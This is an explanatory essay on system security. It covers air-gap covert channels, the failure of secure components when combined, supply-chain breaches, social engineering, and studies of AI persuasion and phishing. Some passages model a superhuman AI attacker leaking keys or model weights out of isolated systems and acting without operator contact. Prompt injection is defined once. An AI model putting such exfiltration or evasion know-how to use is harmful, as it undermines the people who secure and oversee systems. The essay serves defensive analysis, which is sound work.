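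At 1,000 bits a second, sending a 256-bit key takes 0.26 seconds, a megabyte of documents takes a little over two hours, and a terabyte takes about 250 years. Even BitJabber would need about ten months to send a terabyte, and its receiver would have to stay within three metres the whole time.

An air gap therefore protects large secrets well, such as a national database, an archive of satellite images or an AI model with a trillion parameters, which takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. But once an attacker's program is inside, it can leak keys and passwords over almost any signal, because they are so short. The company's signing key is safe only while nobody gets malicious code onto the server.

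Even large secrets are safe only if nobody carries them out of the building. An employee who takes out a full one-terabyte drive once a day moves data at an average of 93 million bits a second, about 300 times as fast as BitJabber.

### Diodes, shielding and rules about drives

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. Typically, one end has a light source and the other has only a light sensor. Software can't reverse the direction, however clever its author is, because the hardware to send data back isn't there. A power station can use a diode to publish its readings without letting anyone send commands in through the same link. An intelligence agency can point one the other way, to bring documents in without letting any out.

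The signing server needs traffic in both directions because files must go in and signatures must come out. Two diodes would let the company inspect each direction separately, but a malicious file could still enter through one and secrets could leave through the other.

A malicious signing program could even leak the key through the signatures. Many signature schemes include a random number, so each file has a huge number of valid signatures. The program could keep making signatures for a file until the last eight bits of one matched the first eight bits of the key, which would take about 256 attempts. It could then use the next file to send the next eight bits. After 32 files, the attacker could read the whole key from the company's published signatures, without a receiver near the server. Full Domain Hash with RSA prevents this leak, because each file has only one valid signature.

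Shielding blocks radio in both directions. When Staat and colleagues put their board in a plastic case wrapped in aluminium foil, or in a shielding box, it stopped receiving their signal. They warn that the usual tests for shielded equipment measure only what gets out, so passing one doesn't guarantee that nothing gets in. A metal box also has to let power cables through, and low-frequency magnetic fields like the one MAGNETO uses can pass through ordinary shielding. To stop sound and light, the company could remove the server's speakers, cover its indicator lights and ban phones and watches from the room, though Guri notes that such bans are hard to enforce.

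USB drives are the most urgent problem, since every attack in ESET's survey used them. *Mind The Gap* (2024) lists several known breaches of air gaps, including one in which the worm Agent.btz infected a classified US military network. The military responded in 2008 by banning USB drives. But most isolated systems occasionally need new data and software, and a compromised supplier can put malicious code in a genuine update.

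A less drastic rule would be to use each drive or disc for one trip in one direction and then destroy it. This would stop GoldenJackal's method of control, which depends on the same drive going back and forth. It wouldn't stop the first infection, after which a program like Stuxnet can work without further contact.

### What does intelligence add?

A superhuman attacker could find better channels out of an air-gapped computer, though it couldn't exceed a channel's capacity, send light backwards through a data diode or make an employee's drive arrive sooner. GSMem, an early attack that used radio signals from memory chips, reached 1,000 bits a second, and BitJabber later reached 300,000 from the same kind of source. Some of the gain probably came from a better receiver, since GSMem used a modified phone. Shannon's formula limits the capacity of each channel, but not how many channels a computer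 has.

Searching for channels is also easy to automate. Staat and colleagues tested one board with 87 possible inputs, 64 settings for each and 81 radio frequencies, or about 450,000 combinations. Many of the best combinations worked on other boards of the same model, so an attacker could buy an identical device and do the search on that. Shielding would still weaken undiscovered radio channels, because it works regardless of which component is transmitting.

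A smarter program could also get more out of a slow channel by choosing what to send. Current tools mostly copy files that match a pattern. A program that understood the files could read a terabyte and send only the few pages that matter. Shannon estimated that English text contains about one bit of information per letter. If both ends had a language model good enough to compress text to that size, a channel at one bit a second could carry about 15,000 words a day. This would make an air gap much less useful for protecting plans or research results, but it wouldn't help an attacker steal an AI model, which is useless if most of it is missing.

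The greatest advantage of a capable program might be that it could work without exchanging messages with its operators. Stuxnet's developers had to learn about the plant in advance, and GoldenJackal's operators had to wait for a drive to travel out and back before they could act on what their malware found. A program that could explore the network and make its own decisions would only need to get in once.

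For now, computing power limits which AI models an attacker can run behind an air gap. The strongest models need many specialized processors, which a signing server doesn't have, so an attacker would have to send in a smaller, less capable one. An isolated network that already runs large AI models would give the intruder much more computing power.

Intelligence would also help with the first infection. ESET counted more than ten critical flaws in ten years just in how Windows handles shortcut files, and a superhuman attacker could probably find others in whatever software reads the drive. The company could make this harder by reading incoming files with a small, formally verified program. The attacker would also need someone to bring the drive in, either by accident or after being persuaded.

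## Why do secure parts add up to insecure systems?

A company could have a sound signature scheme, a verified kernel and a server in a shielded room, and an attacker might still get a malicious update signed. Schneier points out in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that people have to implement cryptography in software, run it on hardware, connect it to a network and configure it, and that each step adds weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses appear only when people connect parts that work correctly on their own.

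### Two safe programs that leak together

Noninterference means that secret inputs do not affect public outputs. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982, and seL4's confidentiality theorem is a version of it. Programs that make random choices need a different definition, because their outputs can vary even when the secret stays the same. A natural definition is that every public output must be possible whatever the secret input was.

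*Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs* describes a program by Wittbold and Johnson that shows why this isn't enough. The program picks a random bit x, shows it only to the secret side and receives a bit y in return. It publishes 0 if x and y are equal and 1 if they differ. Since x is random, the published bit reveals nothing about y, as with a one-time pad.

Suppose a second program holds a secret bit z and supplies y, replying with x if z is 0 and with the opposite of x if z is 1. This program publishes nothing, so it can't leak z by itself. But once the two programs are connected, the published bit always equals z, and a 256-bit key leaks in 256 rounds. The one-time pad is secure only if the message doesn't depend on the key, and connecting the programs makes the message depend on it. O'Neill and colleagues therefore require every public output to be possible no matter what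 strategy the secret side uses to choose its inputs.

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) works through an example in which two machines process secret jobs and pass them on. When a public user cancels the work, a machine with no job waiting has a 50% chance of printing "nothing to cancel". If each machine always finishes its jobs before the cancellation arrives, secret users can't affect how often it prints the message.

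When the machines are connected in a loop, each passes its finished jobs to the other. A job then circulates forever, so one machine is always holding it when the cancellation arrives. Both machines print the message a quarter of the time if there are no jobs, but they never both print it if there is one. A malicious program on the secret side can therefore send a signal by submitting a job or holding it back. McLean calculated that each cancellation carries about a sixth of a bit, so leaking a 256-bit key would take roughly 1,500 cancellations.

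McLean attributed the failure to feedback, since the property survives if the first machine passes jobs to the second and nothing comes back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference is preserved without feedback, and found a way of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback. McLean also described a stricter property, separability, which survives feedback but doesn't let public events affect secret ones at all. This rules out, for example, a system that sends its secret-level users a log of public activity.

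Practical tools check a weaker condition. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) showed that two programs can each satisfy this condition but become insecure when they run in parallel.

### Universal composability

Cryptographic protocols have the same problem. Suppose bidders in an auction submit encrypted bids. Some encryption schemes hide numbers well but let anyone add one to a number while it is still encrypted. A rival could use this to outbid somebody by a dollar without knowing the bid.

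In 2001 Ran Canetti published a definition of security that rules this out. It compares the real protocol with an imaginary one in which an honest referee collects the bids and announces the winner. The real protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, some attack on the referee's version looks the same to an observer who controls everything else on the network, including any other protocols running at the same time. The auction fails this test because nobody can ask the referee to bid one dollar more than an unknown bid.

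By Canetti's theorem, designers can replace the referee in any larger system with a protocol that passes this test. Any attack on the system with the protocol would also have worked on the version with the referee. Designers can therefore analyse the larger system as if the referee existed, then do the same for the next protocol.

Many tasks are impossible under this standard without outside help. Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved that two parties can't exchange the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope unless they share something they both trust, such as a random string published by an honest person. Whoever chooses the string may be able to keep a secret back door, like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. Protocols that meet the standard also tend to be slower. And the basic theorem applies only when each protocol has its own secrets, but real systems often use one key for several purposes.

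### The confused deputy

In the 1970s a compiler at the computer company Tymshare had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing file told the compiler to save its debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. Norm Hardy, who described the incident in 1988, called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority.

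The operating system had checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but not for whom it was writing. In a capability system such as seL4, the user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who isn't allowed to change the billing file would have no such capability to give. The compiler would use its own capability only to write the statistics.

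Capabilities help less when the deputy is supposed to have the authority and has to judge each request. The signing server must sign whatever the company's build machine sends, so an attacker who controls the build machine doesn't need the key. In 2020 the software maker SolarWinds discovered that intruders had altered one of its products while its own machines were building it. SolarWinds had signed the result and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers, whose computers correctly found the signatures valid.

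### Two hundred settings

Suppose the company's server, firewall and cloud account have 200 security settings between them, and each setting has an independent 99.5% chance of being right. The chance that all are right is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. To get the chance of any error below 1%, the company would need to set each one correctly 99.995% of the time.

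Real mistakes are correlated, because administrators copy settings from templates and misunderstand related settings in the same way. In the extreme case, a system's 200 settings are either all right or all wrong. The average is still one mistake per system, but only one system in 200 has any. Templates therefore make most systems safer, but an attacker who finds a mistake in a popular template can use it against everyone who copied it.

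The calculation also assumes that each setting is right or wrong by itself. Many wrong settings are harmless, and two reasonable settings can be dangerous together. For example, a firewall may be set to pass requests to internal services, and one of those services may be set to hand out passwords. Two hundred settings form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. No administrator checks all of these, but an AI system could. The company would have an advantage in this search because it can read its whole configuration, while an outside attacker has to infer much of it.

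### Microsoft, Capital One and xz

In 2023 attackers linked to China read email from 22 organizations, including the US State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reconstructed the attack the following year. Microsoft's login service gives users signed tokens that prove who they are. The attackers had obtained a 2016 key that could sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it had stopped replacing consumer keys by hand after a cloud outage and hadn't yet automated the process.

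The consumer key should not have given access to government email. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business keys in one place, for programs that served both kinds of customer. Its software library checked that a token's signature was valid, but not whether the key behind it was allowed to sign for that kind of account. When the business email team adopted the shared system in 2022, its developers assumed the library checked both.

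The signature scheme wasn't broken, and the library correctly verified the signatures it received. The failure occurred where the email program used the library, because each team left the second check to the other. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, but it couldn't determine how the attackers got the key.

The Capital One breach of 2019 was a confused-deputy attack. The bank kept customer records in Amazon's cloud, where an internal service gives each server temporary credentials. A former Amazon engineer got a misconfigured firewall to pass a request to that service and return the firewall's credentials. The firewall had permission to read the bank's stored files, although it didn't need that access. The attacker used its credentials to copy data on about 106 million people.

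Amazon's storage service worked as designed, since it released the files only to an authorized account. The attacker didn't need to break the encryption, because the stolen credentials also allowed the files to be decrypted. The failure was in the connection between the firewall and the service that supplied its credentials, and the excessive permission made it much worse. Most Social Security numbers stayed safe because the bank had replaced them with substitutes that needed separate keys to reverse. Amazon later added a version of the credentials service that requires an extra step, which a firewall tricked in this way usually can't perform.

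In the xz case, an attacker deliberately put the weakness into the system. xz is a free compression tool that one volunteer had maintained for years. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, gradually gained control over releases and added a back door in early 2024. The attacker hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were in the release packages but not in the public source code, where other programmers were most likely to look.

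The back door targeted the remote-login program OpenSSH, which doesn't use xz. But several Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to report its status to another system component, which loaded xz's code. The back door could then intercept a login check and run commands for anyone with the attacker's private key. OpenSSH's own code and cryptography had no flaw. The weakness was in how the parts were connected, which let a compression library run inside a login program.

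Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door in March 2024 because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. It had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but few working servers. A more careful attacker wouldn't have caused the delay, so we can infer little from this discovery about how many better-made back doors remain hidden.

### Trust in the tools

Careful reading of the source code might have caught xz, but Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, showed in 1984 that even this isn't always enough. His attack works in three steps:

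1. Change the compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program.
2. Change it again so that it adds both changes whenever it compiles a new version of the compiler.
3. Compile this compiler, then delete both changes from its source code.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean, but every new compiler built with the old one inherits the attack. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust a program unless they also trust everyone who made the tools used to build it. The same argument applies to processors and the machines that make them.

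David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect this attack with a second, independent compiler. A tester uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and the process involves no random variation, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. To escape detection, the attacker would have to corrupt the second compiler in a compatible way.

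Developers can also reduce the number of tools they have to trust. In 2023 the GNU Guix project showed that it could build its software collection from source code starting with a program of 357 bytes, small enough for a person to check by hand. The build still ran on an existing kernel and processor, which users would have to trust.

### How common are these failures?

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has the most extensive recent figures, covering more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers, supplied the cases, and Verizon sorted them into common categories. Companies other than the victim were involved in 48% of the breaches, up from 30% the year before.

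The figure covers more than attacks like xz, because Verizon counts a breach as involving a third party if the attacker exploited a flaw in a supplier's product, even on the victim's own machines. It therefore includes many breaches through ordinary unpatched software. It also includes cases like the 2025 theft from users of Drift, a chat tool made by Salesloft. Attackers stole the tokens that let Drift read its customers' records at the software company Salesforce, then used them to copy the records.

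Misconfiguration looks less common, but Verizon defines it narrowly, as putting a data store on the internet without proper access controls. Employee errors caused 1,750 breaches, about 8% of the total, and misconfiguration was among the three most common kinds. Verizon would probably count a breach as hacking if an outsider exploited bad settings to break in, as happened at Capital One. Security researchers find most exposed data stores, and Verizon doesn't know how often somebody else has already copied the data.

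Suppliers are often slow to fix bad settings. In a sample of 354 weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts, half were still unfixed after almost eight months.

The sample isn't random, since contributors can report only the breaches that somebody noticed, and Computer Weekly notes that it skews towards North America. The figures also describe attackers who stop looking once they find an easy way in, so the figures can't show how many systems would resist an attacker that kept looking.

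### How defenders can protect the joins

Defenders can limit what a failure where components connect exposes by keeping the trusted computing base small, as the engineers did in the helicopter tests of seL4. The bank's use of separate keys also limited the exposure, because an attacker with the firewall's credentials couldn't recover most of the Social Security numbers.

Secure defaults help because many people never change their settings. In 2021 Google turned on two-step login for more than 150 million people who hadn't asked for it, and reported that compromises of those accounts fell by half. But attackers can adapt. After Microsoft announced that Office would block macros (small programs inside documents) in files from the internet, the security company Proofpoint saw the use of macro attachments fall by about 66% in eight months. Use of other file types that avoided the block rose by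 nearly 175%.

Computers can also check a configuration against every possible request. Amazon translates its customers' access rules into logic and uses a solver to check, for example, whether any outsider could read a particular set of files. The problem is related to SAT, so it can be extremely hard, but real access rules are usually easy to analyse. In 2022 Amazon reported running about a billion of these queries a day. It is hard to know how many breaches this has prevented.

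A company still has to check for the right thing. Checking whether outsiders had direct access to Capital One's files would have found nothing wrong, since only authorized accounts could read them. It would have been better to check whether any machine that takes requests from the internet could also read customer records. An AI system could help defenders think of such checks and run them whenever somebody changes a setting.

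Checking connected parts together works best when one organization controls both. Capital One could have checked its firewall and storage together, but Drift's customers couldn't inspect how Salesloft protected their tokens. They could only have limited which records those tokens gave access to.

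## Can an attacker go through the people instead?

Most secure systems leave some authority with people. At the company with the signing server, somebody approves each update, somebody restores access for employees who lose their passwords, and technicians repair the machine. An attacker who deceives or recruits one of them can use that person's authority to get a valid signature on a malicious update without breaking any cryptography.

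Designers can't simply remove this authority, because someone has to be able to override the server to repair it after a fault. Someone also has to be able to restore access, or one lost password could lock the company out for good.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders, with four experiments, 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The table shows the average shift in agreement compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

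| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

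The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The AI only tied with the coached debaters when it was limited to human length and speed. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. An AI impersonating a colleague would have to write short, slow messages, so it might lose much of this advantage.

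In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

Giving away part of £1 is legal, kind and nearly free, whereas an employee who hands over a signing key breaks a rule and risks being fired. The employee can also ask a colleague first. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that they tested only low-stakes text conversations between strangers. Most of the effect on people's opinions faded within ten months, but an attacker would need it to last only until the employee complied.

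But an attacker can disguise its request for a key as something an employee does every day. This takes believable details more than good arguments, because the attacker doesn't have to convince anyone that giving away a key is a good idea.

### Tests of AI-written phishing

A phishing message impersonates someone trustworthy to make the reader click a link, open a file or reveal a password. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested personalized emails on 101 people in four groups. AI-written emails and emails written by human experts each got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for a control email. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 25 people, so the true rates could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

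*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) reports a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university. Software searched the web for each email address and wrote a message based on what it found, for about three cents each. About 10% of recipients clicked, compared with about 4% for generic emails. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each email got 24% to click, though on only 100 people.

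The two trials disagree about whether AI matches human experts, probably in part because Czybik and colleagues used small models that an attacker could run privately. They had also warned the staff to expect phishing. But they overstate the benefit of personalization when they say it almost tripled the click rate, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information. Among employees with public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails, depending on the group.

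The exact click rate matters less if the attacker needs only one click. If 30 employees each have a 4% chance of clicking, independently of one another, there is a 71% chance that at least one will. At 10%, the chance is 96%. A company should therefore expect somebody to click and make sure that one click can't do much damage.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) measured app installs rather than clicks. It had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, one human and one secretly an AI. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). The human partners weren't professional scammers, and they recommended a different app from the AI.

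Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an AI system that phoned 240 people playing employees of an imaginary company. It got confidential information from 52% of them. Warnings helped, but 33% of the group given the strongest warning still gave the information away. The secrets were fictitious, so the participants had little reason to protect them.

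Together, these trials show that AI can deceive people cheaply, sometimes as well as experts can. They don't show how often an AI could get an administrator to hand over a real key, which would be hard to test ethically.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, which is meant to keep keys offline, and at least three people had to sign every withdrawal. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets.

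The signers used a web page run by an outside supplier, Safe. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attack began when somebody deceived one of Safe's developers. The attackers, whom investigators identified as North Korea's Lazarus group, used the developer's computer to change the page's code. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what happened next:

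1. The page worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers.
2. When a signer approved the transfer, the page sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet to be signed.
3. The page then put the original details back next to the new signature, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.
4. Once the attackers had three signatures, they submitted the false transaction. It replaced the program controlling the cold wallet with one of their own, which let them empty it.

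The signatures on the false transaction were valid, and Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* notes that the attackers didn't exploit any flaw in the wallet's program. The system correctly verified that three authorized people had signed, but it couldn't check whether they knew what they were signing.

Some hardware wallets, the small devices that hold a signer's key, could have displayed the real transaction on their own screens, but only as long strings of digits. One visible difference was a setting that had changed from 0 to 1, and Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with that setting at 1 a month earlier.

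Requiring three people helped little because they all relied on the same page. If each signer had a one in ten chance of missing a false transaction, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. If a false display that fools one signer usually fools the others too, the chance could be close to one in ten.

Two weeks before the Bybit theft, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits predicted that any billion-dollar theft that year would come from a failure in how people run a system (operational security), not from a flaw in the program. Trail of Bits recounts this prediction in *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), but wrongly guessed that the attackers had compromised the signers' own devices. Investigators instead found the malicious code in Safe's online storage. Somebody removed it from the live page two minutes after the theft, according to Sikder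 (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*.

### Security keys

A hardware security key is a small device that proves who is logging in. It uses a different secret for each website. When an employee logs in, the browser sends the device the address of the site it is connected to, and the device signs that address together with a random number from the site. If the employee is on a fake page, the real site won't accept the signature. A code sent by text message doesn't have this protection, because the employee can type it into the fake page and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one.

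Google and New York University studied 350,000 attempts to hijack accounts, according to TechSpot's *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*. HotHardware's *Google Preaches Importance Of Basic Account Hygiene To Combat Hackers* reports that text-message codes stopped 76% of targeted attacks, prompts on the user's phone stopped 90% and security keys stopped all of them. In 2017, Google required its more than 85,000 employees to use security keys. Engadget's *Mandatory keys cut successful phishing attacks on Google to zero* (2018) quotes the company as saying it had confirmed no account takeovers since then.

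These results may overstate the benefit of security keys, because people who choose to use one are probably more careful than average and attackers may have moved on to easier accounts. CyberScoop reported that Google's researchers also found the benefit hard to quantify, since it consists of attacks that didn't succeed. But how the keys work is better evidence than the statistics. An employee can believe everything on the fake page and still be unable to give the attacker a usable login, so being more persuasive doesn't help the attacker at this step.

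An attacker can still infect the employee's computer and take over the session after a genuine login. Security keys also wouldn't have prevented the Bybit theft, because its signers were on the real site. A key verifies who is logging in but doesn't check whether the page displays accurate information.

### Which other defences rely on judgement?

Fixed rules can prevent a deceived person from doing much harm. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that only allowed ordinary transfers. If that wallet had also been restricted to Bybit's own addresses, the signers' mistake would have cost the exchange nothing. The signing server could similarly refuse to sign an update unless two separate machines had built identical files from the approved source code.

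The attacker would then try to deceive whoever can change the rules or approve the source code. The company could impose a two-day delay on any change to the rules and notify several people when the delay begins. If the machine enforces the delay, nobody can talk an employee into skipping it. But a delay helps only if somebody notices the change and objects, and it holds up urgent repairs.

An independent display is a separate device that shows approvers what they are about to sign. It gets the data directly and shares as little software as possible with the main computer. This would stop an altered web page from hiding the transaction, but approvers still have to read and understand the display, and someone who approves a hundred routine requests a week may stop looking at it.

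Two-person approval also depends on judgement. It works best when the approvers check different things, which Bybit's signers did not do. For example, one approver could compare the update with the source code while the other calls the engineer who requested it, using a number already on file.

The company could give one of these jobs to an AI system, which wouldn't get bored. But *SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026) tested 11 AI models on simulated scams and found every model fell for some of them. In the Chinese-language tests, the attacks succeeded between 16.9% and 84.3% of the time, depending on the model. An AI reviewer could still help if it caught attacks that people missed. Adding a second copy of the same model would help much less, because a message that fools one would probably fool the other.

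### Bribery, threats and account recovery

These checks assume that the approver wants to do the right thing. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support workers to copy customers' personal data. The workers had no access to customers' keys, so the criminals still had to trick customers into sending them money.

The company can limit what an attacker gains by bribing an employee if it divides a secret among several people. In 1979 Adi Shamir showed how to split a key into five shares so that any three recover it, but two reveal nothing, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. The key is one coefficient of a random quadratic curve, and each employee gets a point on the curve. Three points determine the curve, but two are consistent with every possible key. An attacker would have to recruit three employees instead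 of one, though the company would lose the key if any three employees lost their shares.

Recruiting people is also risky, because any of them might report the offer. If each employee has a 30% chance of doing so, an attacker who approaches five has an 83% chance of being reported. A superhuman attacker could improve its odds by studying stolen messages to find employees who are in debt, angry with the company or easy to blackmail. It could also approach people at many companies and need only a few to agree.

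Someone acting under threat can pass every identity check. Coercion is still possible when a system enforces delays and requires approvers in different cities, but it is harder because the attacker has to control several people until the delay ends.

Account recovery can undo the protection of a security key. In 2025 the cleaning-products maker Clorox sued the contractor that ran its help desk, alleging that the contractor's staff had given a hacker new passwords without checking who was calling. Similarly, if an employee who loses a security key can log in with a text-message code, an attacker can claim to have lost the key and then only has to get past the code.

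Google's system avoids some of this by demanding the strongest proof available for the account. Help Net Security's *How effective are login challenges at preventing Google account takeovers?* explains that an attacker who fails that test can't choose an easier one, but a real owner who fails it can be locked out too. A company could give each administrator a spare security key to keep in a safe, and replace lost keys only in person. An attacker would then have nobody to persuade over the phone, but an administrator who lost both keys while travelling would have to come back to the office.

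## Could a superhuman attacker find kinds of attack nobody knows?

Most new attacks exploit a kind of mistake that people already knew about. Occasionally somebody discovers a new attack class, a family of attacks that exploit the same kind of broken assumption, and systems that had seemed safe turn out to be vulnerable. This history is the basis of a common argument that a superhuman attacker could get into anything:

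1. People keep discovering new attack classes.
2. Each one broke an assumption that experts hadn't noticed they were making.
3. A much better mind would notice more of these assumptions.
4. Therefore even today's best systems are probably open to attack classes that nobody knows about.

*AI safety mindset*, an article on how to reason about AIs smarter than people, recommends asking of any design whether there is some clever and unexpected way around it. This is a good habit for a designer, but it doesn't establish how often such a way exists.

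### Attacks that cross layers

Engineers build computers in layers, and people who work on one layer usually take the ones below it for granted. For example, a programmer treats memory as a list of numbers that stay the same until a program changes them, while a chip designer knows that each bit is a small electric charge that leaks away.

*Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on LessWrong, argues that some attacks are invisible to anyone who examines one layer at a time. In his example, a program on an air-gapped server leaks data by varying the noise of the hard drive, which a nearby microphone picks up. Someone checking only the software would see a program using the disk, and someone checking only the hardware would see a microphone next to a machine with no speakers.

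Ruthenis contrasted the mathematician, who secures each layer on the assumption that the layers below it work, with the hacker, who expects every layer to leak. The essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* similarly describes hacking as ignoring a system's abstractions and treating the system as parts for building something else. Ruthenis thought that, from the hacker's point of view, it is nearly impossible for anyone short of a superintelligence to build a reasonably complicated system that would withstand a superintelligent attack.

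Attacks can cross layers in surprising ways. In 2023, researchers led by Ben Nassi recovered a secret key from a phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers. The phone and the speakers shared a USB hub, so the phone's calculations slightly changed the power reaching the speakers, which changed the brightness of the light.

This is probably the best support for the third premise, because human experts specialize. Few people know both how memory chips hold their charge and where encryption software keeps its keys, but an AI system can know both. But defenders can also work across layers. For example, a wall between the speakers and the camera stops the attack on the phone, whatever software the phone runs.

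### Nine attack classes

The table gives dates for nine well-known classes, five of which need explaining:

- **Memory corruption** means making a program write data outside the space set aside for it, often over something the program relies on.
- **SQL injection** means typing database commands into something like a web form, so that the database runs them.
- **Return-oriented programming** means building an attack from short pieces of code already in the victim's memory. It defeats protections that stop an attacker from adding code.
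- **Cold-boot attacks** involve cutting a computer's power and reading encryption keys from its memory before they fade. Chilling the memory chips gives the attacker more time.
- **Prompt injection** means hiding instructions in text that an AI model reads, such as a web page, so that the model obeys them.

| Attack class | Weakness existed | Published | Earlier hint | Assumption it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
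| Memory corruption | 1960s | 1972 | None known | Data stays inside the space set aside for it |
| Timing analysis | 1978 | 1996 | 1970s: a trick that revealed passwords one character at a time | An attacker sees only the result of a computation |
| SQL injection | 1979 | 1998 | 1960s: callers controlled telephone exchanges by imitating their signalling tones | A database can tell data from commands |
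| Padding oracles | 1991 | 1998 | 1980s: proofs that an attacker who can keep learning one bit can decrypt RSA | An error message reveals nothing useful |
| Return-oriented programming | 1997 | 2007 | 1997: attacks that called existing library functions | An attacker who can't add code can't run a program |
| Cold-boot attacks | 1970 | 2008 | 1978: chilled memory kept its data for a week | Memory goes blank when the power goes off |
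| Rowhammer | 2010 | 2014 | 2012: Intel patent applications | Reading one row of memory doesn't change another |
| Speculative execution | 1995 | 2018 | 2017: a blog post about a failed attempt | Discarded work has no effect |
| Prompt injection | 2020 | 2022 | 1998: SQL injection | A model can tell its owner's instructions from other text |

The median lag between a weakness first existing and its publication is about ten years, and the longest is 38. Some of the starting dates are debatable. The lag for SQL injection is 19 years counting from the first commercial SQL database, but only three or four counting from when websites began passing strangers' input to databases. The table also omits weaknesses nobody has found yet, so the typical lag is probably longer than the table's median.

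The first premise therefore looks right, but the second is only partly true. For eight of the nine classes, someone had already noticed something closely related. The designers had overlooked an assumption that other experts had begun to question. For example, in July 2017 the researcher Anders Fogh described his attempt to read a kernel's memory through speculative execution. He called it a negative result, but other researchers announced working attacks less than six months later.

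These hints make the third premise more plausible by suggesting that finding a new class of attack may not take genius. The cold-boot attack combined a laboratory result from 1978 with the fact that disk encryption keeps its key in memory while the computer is on. Anyone who had read the research on both could have made the connection years earlier.

### The chance that the next find is new

Codebreakers in the Second World War similarly wanted to know how likely the next observation was to be of a kind they had never seen. Alan Turing found an answer, which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance of seeing a new kind is about n₁/N, where N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

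As an invented example, suppose investigators have recorded 20 attacks:

| Kind of attack | Number recorded |
|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 9 |
| SQL injection | 5 |
| Timing analysis | 3 |
| Padding oracle | 1 |
| Cold boot | 1 |
| Rowhammer | 1 |

Three kinds appear once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 3/20, or 15%. If we shuffle the 20 reports, the last one is of a kind missing from the other 19 only if it is one of the three reports whose kind appears once, and the chance of that is 3 in 20. The twenty-first report should be about as likely to be of a new kind as the twentieth was.

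The estimate depends on how people sort attacks into kinds. If the investigators counted cold-boot attacks and Rowhammer as one kind, "attacks on memory chips", only padding oracles would appear once and the estimate would fall to 5%. No way of sorting attacks is obviously correct. For example, prompt injection, SQL injection and the old telephone trick could reasonably count as one kind, because they all exploit systems that take commands and data through the same channel.

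The formula also assumes that the next find comes from the same kind of search as the earlier ones. A birdwatcher who has gone out every morning for years may have only a 1% chance of seeing a new species tomorrow morning, but can't infer much from that about what they would see at night. A superhuman attacker might likewise search where people rarely have.

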